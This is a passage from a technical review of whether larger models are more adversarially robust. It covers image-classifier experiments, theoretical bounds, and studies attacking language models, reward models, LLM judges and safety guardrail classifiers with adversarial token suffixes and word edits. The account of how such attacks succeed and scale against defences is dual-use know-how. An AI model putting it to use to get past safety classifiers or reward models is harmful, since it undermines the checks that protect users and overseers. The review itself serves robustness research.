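The attack also targeted the network rather than the human judges, and Bartoldson and colleagues point out that their figures do not measure how people would do under a direct attack. An attacker who could compute the gradients of a person's visual system, as PGD does for a network, would presumably find other changes that mislead people more often. The 90.46% measures how often the right object remains visible in images made to fool one network, and attacking another network would produce a different set of images.

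The close match between this figure and the fitted plateau is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, because both numbers could easily move by a few points. Even then, they would still support a ceiling of around 90%.

### Perturbations that change what people see

Larger experiments confirm that small perturbations can change what people see. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) reports that images altered to fool ordinary networks could also mislead people who saw them only briefly. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) compared attacks on ordinary networks with attacks on adversarially trained ones. They recruited 119 people online, showed each photograph for a fifth of a second, and asked them to choose among nine classes, such as dog, bird and crab.

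The photographs were 224 × 224 pixels, and the limit applied to the total length of the perturbation (the square root of the sum of the squared changes). Random noise of length 30 has little effect on what people see. Perturbations of the same length computed on an ordinary ResNet-50 also barely changed people's answers. But when Gaziv and colleagues computed them on an adversarially trained ResNet-50, about 90% of the answers no longer matched the original class.

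The attacks could also steer people towards a chosen class, which people picked about 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Blending in a real photograph of that class, within the same limit, had no such effect. Showing the pictures for longer, up to 0.8 seconds, made little difference to how often the attacks disrupted people's answers, so brief viewing does not explain the disruption.

The 90% rate does not carry over to CIFAR-10, because the perturbations were larger. A perturbation of length 30, spread evenly over all the pixel values, changes each by about 20/255, two and a half times the usual CIFAR-10 limit. People were also harder to fool than the networks. Perturbations typically had to be about twice as strong to make people err as often as a second adversarially trained ResNet-50 that had not been used to compute them.

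These results suggest why invalid images would become a problem only as networks improve. An ordinary network relies partly on patterns that people do not notice, so an attack can change its answer without changing what people see. A robust network relies more on the shapes and textures that people use, so an attack has to alter those. However, training against larger perturbations does not always make the attacks more misleading. A network trained against perturbations of length 10 produced less disruptive images than one trained against length 3.

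### The lowest error any classifier could reach

Researchers have separately studied whether perfect robust accuracy is mathematically possible. Suppose a cat image and a dog image differ in only one pixel, which is 0.50 in the cat and 0.56 in the dog. With ε = 8/255, or about 0.031, an attacker can change both pixels to 0.53. The two attacked images are then identical, so any classifier must be wrong about one of them. If the dog's pixel were 0.60, the attacker could not make the images match.

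Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, used this observation to calculate the lowest possible error for two classes. They look for the largest number of pairs, with one image from each class, that an attacker could make identical, using each image at most once. Any classifier must misclassify at least one image in each pair. If 100 cats and 100 dogs contain at most ten such pairs, every classifier will misclassify at least 10 of the 200 images, and some classifier will misclassify exactly 10. For 2,000 training images from each of two CIFAR-10 classes, the lowest possible error stayed at zero until ε reached about 0.2, more than six times the usual value. Dohmatob (2020), in *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness*, derived related bounds that depend only on how the classes are distributed.

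*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) measured the distance from each CIFAR-10 training image to the nearest one with a different label. The smallest distance was 0.212, or 54 brightness steps. Test images were at least 56 steps from any training image of another class. An attacker who can move each image by 8 steps can make two images identical only if they are within 16 steps of each other.

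They proved that a perfectly robust classifier exists whenever classes are this far apart. It assigns each picture to the class of the nearest reference image. If the original photograph is among the reference images, an attack moves the picture at most 8 steps from that photograph and leaves it at least 46 steps from any reference image in another class.

A classifier could in principle score 100% on these photographs, even though people see the wrong object in some of the attacked versions. It would have to label a picture "horse" when most people see a dog, which is possible because no dog photograph in the dataset is close to that picture.

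Yang and colleagues caution that their measurements cover only the images in the datasets, not every photograph that could belong to a class. The distance they use also depends only on the pixel value that differs most. With 3,072 values per image, two photographs will almost always differ greatly in at least one, even if both show horses. The wide gaps between classes are therefore weak evidence that a network could learn to label new images perfectly under attack.

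Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, reach the opposite conclusion. They start from the Bayes error, which even the best possible classifier makes because some images could belong to more than one class. A photograph of a dog's back, for example, may look just like a cat. They argue that requiring the same answer throughout a box around each image increases the overlap between classes, and calculate that no classifier can have a certified robust accuracy above 67.49% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255.

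This limit is probably too low. Bartoldson and colleagues' network scores 73.71% against a perturbation four times as large. Both figures could be right, because AutoAttack can miss successful attacks, but it would have to miss many. Zhang and Sun also had to estimate how the images in each class are distributed, and their estimated distributions seem to overlap too much. They put the Bayes error on unmodified images at 3.1% or more, but the best ordinary classifier has an error rate of only 0.5%.

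### Which parts of the plateau a ceiling can explain

A network that classified every valid image correctly and every invalid one incorrectly would score 92.73%. Invalid images can therefore explain why accuracy might level off near 90%, but not why the best network is still at 73.71%. The average person recognised about 1,570 of the valid images that this network got wrong, so those images still contained the information needed to classify them.

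Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss...*, also found a large gap between trained networks and the best possible classifier. They extended the pairing method to more than two classes, where an attacker may be able to make three or more images identical at once. On 3,000 training images of planes, birds and ships, a WRN-28-10 trained with TRADES misclassified about 60% at an attack strength where the lowest possible error was close to zero, so overlap between the classes did not cause these errors. Random guessing would misclassify 67%. Larger architectures helped slightly against weaker attacks and not at all against stronger ones.

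Invalid images might also contribute to the gap by interfering with training. Bartoldson and colleagues show one photograph of a horse that looks partly like a dog after the ten-step attack used in training. Training on it as a horse would add the kind of label noise that Dong and colleagues described. One example cannot show how common such images are, and nobody has measured whether leaving them out of training improves robustness.

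A fixed ceiling also does not explain why accuracy would fall as networks grow. Invalid images could cause a fall only if a larger network classified them more as people do, and so gave the "wrong" answer on images that a smaller network had labelled correctly. Neither human study compared attacks on networks of different sizes, so this has not been tested directly. It probably does not explain the falls that Wu and colleagues observed, because those occurred far below the ceiling and retuning the robustness weight reversed them on the same test images.

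## Comparisons across existing vision models of different sizes

Comparing models that other groups have already trained takes far less compute than training a new set, and it can include sizes that few academic groups could afford to train. However, such models differ in much more than size.

A team at ETH Zurich compared 36 image models in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, published in September 2025. The models have between 20 million and 2.9 billion parameters, and their training sets range from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. They include ResNet-50, with 25.6 million parameters, twelve CLIP models and four sizes of DINOv2, a family trained without labels on 142 million curated images. The team measured the attack success rate, the share of correctly classified images that a model gets wrong once they have been altered. It then fitted a line to the results:

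$$\text{attack success rate (\%)} = 141.18 - 13.39\,\log_{10} N$$

On the fitted line, the attack success rate falls by 13.39 percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters, or 4.0 points for each doubling. The line predicts 42% for ResNet-50 and 20% for the largest DINOv2, which has 1.14 billion parameters. The actual rates were nearly 50% and 10.3%, so the gap between these two models is almost twice as large as predicted. The line reaches zero at about 35 billion parameters. Since the rate can't fall below zero, the trend must flatten somewhere, but we can't tell where from the fit.

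### What the average contains

The success rate is an average over 24 tests in six categories. The last column below gives the results for EVA02-L-14, a CLIP model with 428 million parameters.

| Category | Tests | Change to the image | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random perturbations | 4 | random shift in hue, saturation, contrast or brightness | 6.5% |
| Circle masks | 4 | semi-transparent circles at four opacities | 37.8% |
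| Polygon masks | 7 | semi-transparent coloured polygons | 29.7% |
| Cut-out objects | 3 | object moved to a black or patterned background | 15.5% |
| ImageNet-C | 5 | noise, blur, weather and digital faults at five severities | 15.4% |
| ImageNet-R | 1 | paintings, sketches and other renditions | 6.3% |

Each category counts for one sixth of the overall figure, which is 18.5% for this model. The single ImageNet-R test therefore counts as much as all seven polygon masks combined. The most damaging test, circles at the highest opacity, succeeded on 69.8% of images. An attacker who could choose among the 24 changes would succeed at least that often.

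Unlike PGD perturbations, these changes do not depend on the model under attack. The colour shifts are random, and each mask is the same for every image. The masks also change pixel values far more than the perturbations in most robustness research. The heaviest circles can change a pixel by up to 140 brightness steps, compared with the usual limit of 8 on CIFAR-10 or 4 on ImageNet.

A model can therefore do well on one kind of test and fail the other. On average, about half of ResNet-50's correct answers stayed correct in the ETH Zurich tests. But in the ImageNet results that Croce and colleagues publish with RobustBench's code, an ordinary ResNet-50 has a clean accuracy of 76.52% and a robust accuracy of zero at ε = 4/255. They also give an example in which the two kinds of robustness conflict. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with heavy artificial fog, an ordinary network classified 74.4% correctly,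 while three adversarially trained networks classified 22.0% to 38.8% correctly. Fog is an unfavourable case for adversarial training, which helps on average across the collection of corruptions that includes fog.

### The same family under a worst-case attack

In *Dithering Defense*, Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2026) attacked three sizes of DINOv2 with full access to the networks. The task was to find other photographs of the same Oxford landmark, scored by mean average precision, which is 100% when every correct match ranks above every wrong one. The attacks took 50 steps with ε = 3/255 and pushed the network's internal description of each image away from the original. One of them, SIA, averages its gradients over randomly transformed copies of the image so that the perturbation survives later processing.

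| Network | Parameters | Unmodified images | PGD | SIA | SIA, with dithering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 ViT-S | 21M | 84.46% | 0.46% | 0.63% | 72.03% |
| DINOv2 ViT-B | 86M | 88.17% | 0.46% | 0.87% | 82.76% |
| DINOv2 ViT-L | 300M | 88.91% | 0.46% | 1.56% | 88.85% |

PGD reduced all three networks to the same score, despite a fourteenfold difference in size. DINOv2 had the lowest attack success rates in the ETH Zurich comparison, so a good average there is almost no evidence of resistance to a worst-case attack. Size may still matter, because a much smaller ε might separate networks that all score near zero in the new test.

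The last column mainly shows that larger networks cope better with dithered images. Dithering reduces each colour channel to three levels and spreads the rounding errors over neighbouring pixels, which disrupts the perturbation, and the attacker in this column did not know about it. Belousov and colleagues tested the smallest network against attacks designed to get past the dithering, but one version failed even with no defence in place, leaving classification accuracy at 91.61%. A stronger attack of this kind on all three sizes would test whether the apparently large benefit from size remains when the attacker knows about the dithering.

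The slope of 13.39 points therefore applies to unusual or damaged pictures. The ETH Zurich team recommends repeating the comparison with gradient-based attacks.

### Equal sizes with different training

Even for unusual pictures, the slope does not measure the effect of adding parameters. SwinV2-L has 198 million parameters and a success rate of 16.8%, which is 13 points below the line, a gap as large as the line predicts for a tenfold difference in size. Four CLIP models with the same ViT-L-14 architecture range from 18.5% to 27.1%, depending on how they were trained.

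The team also changed a model's robustness without changing its size. It fine-tuned a ResNet-50 for three epochs on ImageNet, with polygon masks on half of the images, then tested it on ten classes with a different, heavier polygon mask. Accuracy was 87.2%, compared with 26.2% for the original ResNet-50 and 86.5% for DINOv2-B, which has more than three times as many parameters. The improvement did not carry over to masks in new colours.

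Larger models in the collection also tended to have more training data, with a correlation of 0.59. To separate the two, the team fitted a formula with both:

$$\text{attack success rate (\%)} = 137.67 - 12.53\,\log_{10} N - 0.46\,\log_{10} D$$

Comparisons between pairs of models with the same architecture suggest that having ten times as many training images (D) adds more than the half a point implied by a literal reading of the formula.

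| Model | Training images | Fall in success rate from the formula | Actual fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L-14, MetaCLIP data | 400 million to 2.5 billion | 0.4 points | 2.8 points |
| BEiTv2-B | 1.2 million to 14 million | 0.5 points | 5.3 points |

The amount of training data probably looks unimportant across the whole collection partly because the formula leaves out data quality. The two largest SigLIP models trained on about 155 times as many images as DINOv2, but those web images were less carefully curated, and the models were slightly less robust than the largest DINOv2. The size term may also reflect other advantages that the largest models share, such as better training methods. The DINOv2 family is better evidence for the effect of size, because all four models used the same images and robustness rose with the number of parameters.

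### Smaller networks above larger ones

RobustBench ranks networks by their accuracy under worst-case attacks, so its leaderboards avoid the main weakness of the ETH Zurich comparison. The table below shows the top networks on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard as of April 2026, followed by two lower-ranked ones. It leaves out ensembles and networks modified after training.

| Rank | Network | Parameters | Added training images | Robust accuracy, ε = 8/255 |
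|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | WRN-94-16 | 366M | 300M synthetic | 73.71% |
| 3 | WRN-82-8 | 79M | 300M synthetic | 71.59% |
| 4 | RaWRN-70-16 | not listed | 50M synthetic | 71.07% |
| 5 | WRN-70-16 | 267M | 50M synthetic | 70.69% |
| 9 | WRN-28-10 | 36M | 20M synthetic | 67.73% |
| 10 | WRN-28-10 | 36M | 20M synthetic | 67.31% |
| 11 | WRN-70-16 | 267M | real images | 66.56% |
| 12 | WRN-70-16 | 267M | 100M synthetic | 66.10% |
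| 37 | PreActResNet-18 | about 11M | 100M synthetic | 58.50% |
| 47 | WRN-70-16 | 267M | none | 57.14% |

The largest network ranks first, but below it smaller networks often outrank larger ones. Two networks with 36 million parameters rank above two with 267 million. A PreActResNet-18 trained with 100 million synthetic images beats a WRN-70-16 trained without any, although the WRN-70-16 has about 24 times as many parameters. The four WRN-70-16 entries shown here span a range of 13.5 points, all of it due to data, training method and chance.

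The ImageNet list has similar reversals. The code containing the list was last updated in March 2025, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. The list doesn't report added data or parameter counts, so the sizes below are those of the standard architectures.

| Rank | Network | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Swin-L | 197M | 78.62% | 59.68% |
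| 2 | Swin-L | 197M | 78.92% | 59.56% |
| 5 | ConvNeXt-L | 198M | 78.02% | 58.48% |
| 8 | Swin-B | 88M | 76.16% | 56.16% |
| 13 | Swin-L | 197M | 79.36% | 53.82% |
| 16 | ConvNeXt-T with convolutional stem | 29M | 72.72% | 49.46% |
| 19 | XCiT-L12 | 104M | 73.76% | 47.60% |
| 23 | Swin-B | 88M | 74.66% | 38.30% |

ConvNeXt-T, with 29 million parameters, is more robust than XCiT-L12, which is more than three times its size. The two Swin-B networks have the same architecture but differ in robustness by 17.9 points, more than the gap between ConvNeXt-T and the most robust model.

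### Networks from the same paper

Comparing networks that one group trained on the same data removes many differences other than size. RobustBench includes such networks from *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021), *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021) and *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022).

| Paper | Synthetic images | PreActResNet-18 | WRN-28-10 | WRN-70-16 |
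|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* | 100M | 58.50% | 63.38% | 66.10% |
| *Fixing Data Augmentation* | 1M | 56.66% | 60.73% | 64.20% |
| *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable* | 1M | not listed | 61.04% | 63.35% |

Robust accuracy now rises with size in every row. Going from WRN-28-10 to WRN-70-16 adds 2.3 to 3.5 points, or 0.8 to 1.2 per doubling of parameters, close to what Gowal and colleagues found in their controlled sweep. *Fixing Data Augmentation* also reports 64.58% for a WRN-106-16 with roughly 415 million parameters. That is only 0.38 points above its WRN-70-16, a difference that could easily be chance.

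The ImageNet list has the same pattern. Singh and colleagues trained four sizes of ConvNeXt with a convolutional stem, and robust accuracy rose with size, from 49.46% to 52.42%, 56.14% and then 57.70%. The last step more than doubled the number of parameters but added less accuracy than either of the two before it. The smaller gain may be an early sign of a plateau, or the training method may have suited the largest network less well.

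Comparing two models from the same paper doesn't isolate the effect of size if their training data differ. *Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss* (2024) produced both the WRN-28-10 in ninth place and a larger WRN-34-10 that scored only 57.09%, but the smaller network was trained with 20 million synthetic images and the larger with none.

### How much of a leaderboard gap comes from size?

Data and training method are confounders on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, meaning that they change along with model size and also affect robustness. A WRN-28-10 from 2019 scores 59.53%, and the WRN-94-16 from 2024, with ten times as many parameters, scores 73.71%. This 14.2-point difference can't be attributed to size alone.

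But the WRN-28-10 in ninth place scores 67.73% with a newer training method and 20 million synthetic images, so 8.2 points of the 14.2-point gap required no extra parameters. The other 6.0 points reflect both the larger size and the use of 15 times as many synthetic images. By the scaling formula from Bartoldson and colleagues, this increase in size adds about 3.3 points with 500 million training images, or about a quarter of the original gap. The share due to size could be somewhat larger, because the formula tends to overestimate how well small networks do with very large datasets.

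Tuning is harder to account for, because the leaderboards do not show how many settings each group tried. A group aiming for a record has good reason to spend most of its effort on its largest network. The leaderboards also contain mostly successes. For example, the CIFAR-10 leaderboard does not include the WRN-70-16 with which Debenedetti and colleagues failed to match a published result.

In every pair of WideResNets on that list from the same paper and with the same added data, the larger one is more robust. But a group whose larger network did worse would have little reason to submit it, so reversals could be common and still be almost absent from the list.

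A high score is better evidence of what a given size can achieve than a low one, which better data or training might raise. The WRN-82-8 scored 71.59% on CIFAR-10, so 79 million parameters are enough for that result, whatever else contributed to it. The top entry on a list is also not always the best published result. The March 2025 ImageNet list leaves out the billion-parameter network that Wang and colleagues trained, which scored more than 11 points higher than the first-place network.

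## Experiments on language models of different sizes

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. An attacker has to add or replace whole tokens, because a token can't be shifted slightly the way a pixel value can. Experiments therefore limit how many tokens the attacker may alter and how long the search may run, rather than bounding the change by a small ε. Ten added tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 allow about 10⁴⁷ combinations, so any search tries only a tiny fraction of them.

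Wrong answers are hard to define when a model writes freely, so most experiments on model size use classification. A spam email is still spam after ten meaningless tokens are added to the end, so these tests largely avoid a problem in image experiments, where an attacked image can stop matching its label.

### Ten sizes of one family

The most thorough experiment is in *Effects of Scale on Language Model Robustness* by Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), who presented the final version at the ICML conference in 2025 as *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*. They used the ten Pythia models, which span a 1,500-fold range of sizes up to 11.6 billion parameters and all trained on the same 300 billion tokens. The final version adds Qwen2.5, a newer family whose smallest model has 0.5 billion parameters. The team estimates that this model trained on more text than the larger ones, so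 Pythia isolates the effect of size better.

Howe and colleagues fine-tuned the models on six tasks with two possible answers each. The models had to recognise spam, judge whether an IMDB film review was positive, pick the more helpful of two replies, pick the more harmless of two replies, check whether two passwords matched, and find the longer of two words. The attacks added ten tokens, chosen either at random or by a stronger search that used the model's gradients. The team measured robustness by the attack success rate.

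Without adversarial training, larger models were usually more robust, but not reliably. On film reviews, the gradient-guided attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. On the word-length task, size made no difference. These figures depend on how long the attacker searched. Howe and colleagues chose a search length for each task that would show differences between the models, because a longer search succeeded nearly every time against models of every size.

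Chance explains some of the irregularity. In an early summary of the project, *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (Howe, Zając and colleagues, 2024), the team fine-tuned several snapshots of each model, taken from the last 3% of its original training. The differences in robustness between snapshots of the same model could be larger than the effect of doubling its size, and sometimes larger than the effect of a tenfold increase. The team repeated the fine-tuning three to five times per size, but this does not average out the variation, because each Pythia model went through the original training only once.

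### What a longer search gains

Results were more regular when Howe and colleagues varied the attacker's compute. If ρ is the attack success rate and κ the compute spent on the attack, a straight line describes their relationship:

$$\log_{10}\frac{\rho}{1-\rho} = a\,\log_{10}\kappa + b$$

The slope a measures how much the attacker gains from extra compute. If an attack succeeds 10% of the time, ten times the compute raises that to 26% when a = 0.5, but only to 16.5% when a = 0.25.

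On four of the six tasks, the gradient-guided attack gained less from extra compute against larger Pythia models than against smaller ones. On the other two, password matching and word length, size hardly mattered. The team measured attack compute as a fraction of the compute used to train each model, so the larger models' advantage is not just a result of their taking more compute to run. But on spam, a faster and weaker attack gained more from extra compute against larger models than against smaller ones, in both families.

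*Risk Under Pressure* (2026) reports that, among text-generating Qwen2.5 models with up to 7 billion parameters, larger models took up to 20 times as much compute to attack as smaller ones, although the attacks ended with similar success rates. The largest model has 14 times as many parameters as the smallest, so much of the increase may come from the extra compute needed to run it.

### Fewer examples, more compute

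In each round of adversarial training, Howe and colleagues attacked some of the training texts, added the results to a growing pool, and trained on 1,000 texts drawn from the pool and the original data. They lengthened the attack's search from 8 to 64 steps during training, because a fixed attack soon stopped causing mistakes. To keep compute similar across model sizes, they trained the smallest model for 60 rounds and the largest for 5.

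Adversarial training helped far more than size. Before adversarial training, the attack succeeded more than half the time against all but one of the spam classifiers. After five rounds, or 5,000 texts, it succeeded less than 10% of the time against every model tested, and at most 1% of the time against the three largest. On film reviews, the 1,500-fold increase in size cut the attack's success rate from about 99% to 15%. Adversarial training cut it from 95% to 2%, using less than 2% of the original training compute.

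Canale's reanalysis showed that larger models need fewer examples but more compute to bring the attack success rate on spam below 10%. With a tenfold increase in model size, the number of examples needed falls to between 30% and 49% of the original number (95% interval). The estimated increase in compute ranges from 3.5-fold to 4.6-fold, depending on which model size is left out of the analysis. Whether a larger or smaller model is preferable therefore depends on whether examples or compute are scarcer. If people have to write the attacks by hand, a larger model has the advantage of needing fewer examples.

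A larger model did not make up for training on a weak attack. After training against random-token attacks, no Pythia model kept the gradient-guided attack's success rate below the 10% target on spam classification. Mądry and colleagues had found the same with single-step attacks on handwritten digits.

Unlike most image classifiers, the language models kept or improved their clean accuracy during training on the gradient-guided attack. The text task may be easier, because a model can learn to ignore ten strange tokens at the end of a message without changing how it processes the rest. An image perturbation covers the whole picture, so a classifier has no clean part to rely on.

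The team inserted the added tokens elsewhere in the text to check whether the models had learned only to ignore the end. The protection carried over on spam even for the smallest models, but on the harder task of choosing the more harmless reply, it did not for the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. A model may therefore need a minimum size to learn a general defence, and that size seems to depend on the task.

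### An apparent threshold that disappeared

The early summary reported a sharper size threshold. After ten rounds of training on random tokens, only models with more than about 100 million parameters had become more resistant to the gradient-guided attack. Howe and colleagues called this a phase transition and suggested that large models had learned a general rule for handling suspicious endings.

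The final version reports the opposite result, with smaller models gaining more from this training than larger ones when the smallest were trained for up to 250 rounds. The team now suspects that small models detect attacks with simple rules, which they can learn just by seeing many odd endings. The training procedure had also changed in other ways, but the apparent threshold most likely arose because the small models had not trained long enough.

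Training time also affects the comparison between adversarially trained models. In the early experiments, larger models levelled off at higher robustness after 30 rounds, but each round took more compute for them. When the team later plotted results against compute as a fraction of that used in original training, models of different sizes improved at similar rates. Larger Pythia models kept their initial advantage, while the Qwen2.5 models differed less.

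### When both sides spend more

Howe and colleagues also asked how much more compute an attacker needs when the defender trains for longer. They plotted the estimated compute needed for a 2% chance of success against one text as a function of the compute used for adversarial training, with both on logarithmic scales. A slope of 1 means that the attacker must double their compute when the defender doubles theirs. With a slope of 0.5, the attacker needs only 10 times as much compute when the defender uses 100 times as much.

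The slope was near 1 in some settings but typically below it, which favours the attacker. An attack also took orders of magnitude less compute than adversarial training. The two amounts are not quite comparable, because the defender trains once to protect the model on every text, while this attacker must run the attack again for each new text. But someone who needs only one success can keep trying, and the measured slopes give little reason to expect adversarial training alone to raise the compute required beyond that person's reach.

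### A reward model that was most robust at the middle size

A reward model scores another language model's answers, and that model is then trained to produce answers that score higher. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) tested three sizes of Skywork-Reward-V2, a strong family of reward models. As far as they know, these models had no adversarial training. They took 100 questions, each with one good answer and three bad ones, and edited the bad answers until one outscored the good answer or the search reached 512 steps. In a separate test, they inserted an unrelated sentence into the good answer and counted how often its score rose.

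| Parameters | Simple character and word edits | Gradient-guided swaps | Swaps for plausible words | Inserted sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 86.0% (198 steps) | 86.3% (230) | 95.0% (111) | 0.46% |
| 3 billion | 57.3% (347 steps) | 68.3% (308) | 89.7% (180) | 0.56% |
| 8 billion | 84.0% (215 steps) | 88.0% (166) | 93.7% (118) | 2.01% |

The percentages are attack success rates. The 3-billion-parameter model resisted all three kinds of editing best. Inserted sentences worked more often as size grew, with most of the increase between 3 and 8 billion parameters. The gaps of 20 points or more are too large to come from the choice of questions, but there is only one model of each size, and the largest is based on an earlier release of Meta's Llama models than the other two.

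Another result casts doubt on size as the explanation. Tamber and colleagues trained their own reward model from the same 3-billion-parameter Llama model as Skywork's, using far fewer examples than Skywork's 26 million pairs of answers. Simple edits succeeded against their model 93.3% of the time, and against Skywork's 57.3%. This gap between two models of equal size is larger than the gap between any two sizes in the table. Inserted sentences raised their model's scores 2.33% of the time, more often than for Skywork's largest model, and a combination of adversarial training methods cut this to 0.03%.

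Measured robustness also depends on how long the attacker searches. In a test on a retriever, a model that finds relevant passages for a query, adversarial training seemed to reduce the success rate of simple edits from 72% to 9%. When the attacker searched longer and more widely, the rate fell only from nearly 100% to 78%. Comparing model sizes with one short search could exaggerate a difference in the same way.

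### Other families

Robustness rises with size most clearly in retrievers. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (2026) compares Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. On one set of questions, attack success fell from 25.1% to 11.0%, or about 12.5 points per tenfold increase in size. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* reports a similar figure, 13.39 points, but the tasks and attacks differ so much that the match is probably a coincidence. Size helped more against surface changes such as misspellings than against paraphrased or reordered questions, and the trend had exceptions.

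Other studies found no steady improvement:

- *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tests Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters as judges of other models' answers. The share of empty stock phrases that they accepted as correct rose sharply at 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. The smallest judge's lower rate need not mean that it was more robust, since a judge that rejects nearly everything is also hard to fool this way.
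- *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks* (2025) changes words in exam questions. Smaller models often did as well as larger ones from the same family, and in several runs the largest Llama 3.2 model tested, with 11 billion parameters, lost much more accuracy than its smaller relatives.
- *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compares classifiers that flag harmful requests. LlamaGuard-3 scored 59.9% with 1 billion parameters and 48.4% with 8 billion, and ShieldGemma scored 62.4% with 2 billion and 54.7% with 9 billion. These are overall accuracies, so they don't show how much accuracy each model lost because of an attack.
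- *Bigger Is Safer* (2026), mainly a theoretical paper on learning from examples in a prompt, includes a test in which Qwen2.5 models generally tolerated more mislabelled examples as they grew, but the 3-billion-parameter model did slightly better than the 7-billion one.

### Is there a threshold size for text?

None of these experiments establishes a size beyond which language models stop becoming more robust. The best evidence for such a limit was in the early spam results, where robustness levelled off between 100 million and 1 billion parameters. But robustness then began to improve again, and snapshots of a single model differed enough to produce such a pattern. The reward models' robustness peaked at 3 billion parameters, but there was only one model at each of three sizes, so differences in training could easily explain the peak.

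In the early adversarial training experiments, which went up to about 1 billion parameters, robustness almost always rose with size. This resembles the image results more than the erratic pattern among undefended models. But once an attack succeeds only 1% of the time, further improvement is very hard to detect, so the scores could plateau because the attack is too weak. Finding a real threshold would require attacks that still succeed against the largest models.

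Pythia is also a poor test of the idea that training data limits the useful size of a model. Even its largest model was pretrained on about 26 tokens of text per parameter, whereas the image classifiers trained only on CIFAR-10 have far more parameters than images. A fairer test would vary both model size and the number of distinct adversarial examples.

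## Theorems showing that robust fitting needs many parameters

Larger networks have usually been more robust in experiments, but a better training method might have made a small network just as robust. A theorem can rule this out if it covers every function that a network of a given size can represent. The best-known example is the universal law of robustness, which Bubeck and Sellke proved in 2021.

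Suppose there are n training inputs of d numbers each, and each label is a true value plus random noise with variance σ². A model with p parameters fits the data below the noise level if its mean squared error on the training labels is at most σ² − τ, for some τ above zero. No model can do this on new data, because the noise there is unpredictable, so the model must have memorised some of the noise in its training labels. Under conditions explained below, every such model has a Lipschitz constant of at least

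$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) \gtrsim \frac{\tau}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

The symbol ≳ means "at least, up to a constant and some logarithmic factors." Distances here are total lengths, and the inputs have a typical length of about 1.

Fitting n numbers normally takes about n parameters, one for each equation. With p = n, the bound is √d, or about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image. Lowering it to about 1 takes nd parameters, d times as many.

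### Why a smooth function cannot easily fit noise

The law assumes that the inputs have a property called isoperimetry, which means that a smooth function takes nearly the same value at almost all of them. Consider random points of length 1 with 3,072 coordinates. The squares of the coordinates add up to 1, so a typical coordinate is only about 1/√3,072, or 0.018. A function that returns the first coordinate has a Lipschitz constant of 1, yet its values rarely stray more than a few hundredths from zero. Isoperimetry requires something similar of every function with Lipschitz constant L:

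$$\Pr\big(|f(x)-\text{mean}| \ge t\big) \le 2\exp\left(-\frac{d\,t^2}{2cL^2}\right)$$

The constant c depends on how widely the inputs are spread and is about 1 for random points on a sphere. With d = 3,072 and L = 1, the function differs from its mean by 0.1 or more on at most one input in 2.3 million. With L = 10, the same limit applies to differences of 1 or more.

The law can be derived for inputs whose labels, +1 or −1, are set by coin tosses. To fit these labels, a function chosen before seeing the data must be near +1 on about half of the inputs and near −1 on the rest. If the function is smooth, at least one of these values is very rare, with a probability of at most about exp(−d/L²). The inputs are independent, so the chance of fitting all n labels is about exp(−nd/L²). For a collection of N functions, the chance that at least one fits is at most N times as large. This is tiny when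 log N is much smaller than nd/L², that is, when L is much smaller than √(nd/log N). A network has infinitely many possible settings, but rounding its parameters slightly barely changes its output. If each of the p parameters has k distinguishable values, there are k^p functions, and log N is p log k. Apart from the factor log k, the threshold for L is then √(nd/p).

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 images of 3,072 numbers each, so nd is 153.6 million. If L = 1, each parameter can take ten values, and other constants are ignored, a network with 46 million parameters can represent about e^(106 million) functions. The chance that any of them fits random labels is then at most e^(−48 million). With 267 million parameters, the number of functions rises to about e^(615 million), and the argument no longer rules out a smooth fit.

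Real labels are mostly predictable, so Bubeck and Sellke apply the argument to the noise alone. They show that if a model's training error is below the noise level, its outputs must correlate with the noise. A nearly constant function cannot correlate with it, because the noise averages to about zero.

Rounding works only if the parameters are not enormous, since a single number with enough digits can encode a whole function. Bubeck and Sellke construct a three-layer network with one adjustable parameter that fits at least three quarters of the random labels, with a Lipschitz constant that doesn't grow with n. For two-layer networks, Shmalo (2026) proved in *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* that the weights need no limit if the activation function is ReLU or another piecewise linear function. Each ReLU unit puts a kink in the function, and kinks in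 different places cannot cancel, so a function with Lipschitz constant L has no kink that changes its slope by more than 2L, however large the weights are. A smooth fit therefore needs about one hidden unit for each training point, apart from a logarithmic factor, and in high dimensions twice that many units are enough.

### A smooth fit that is useless on new data

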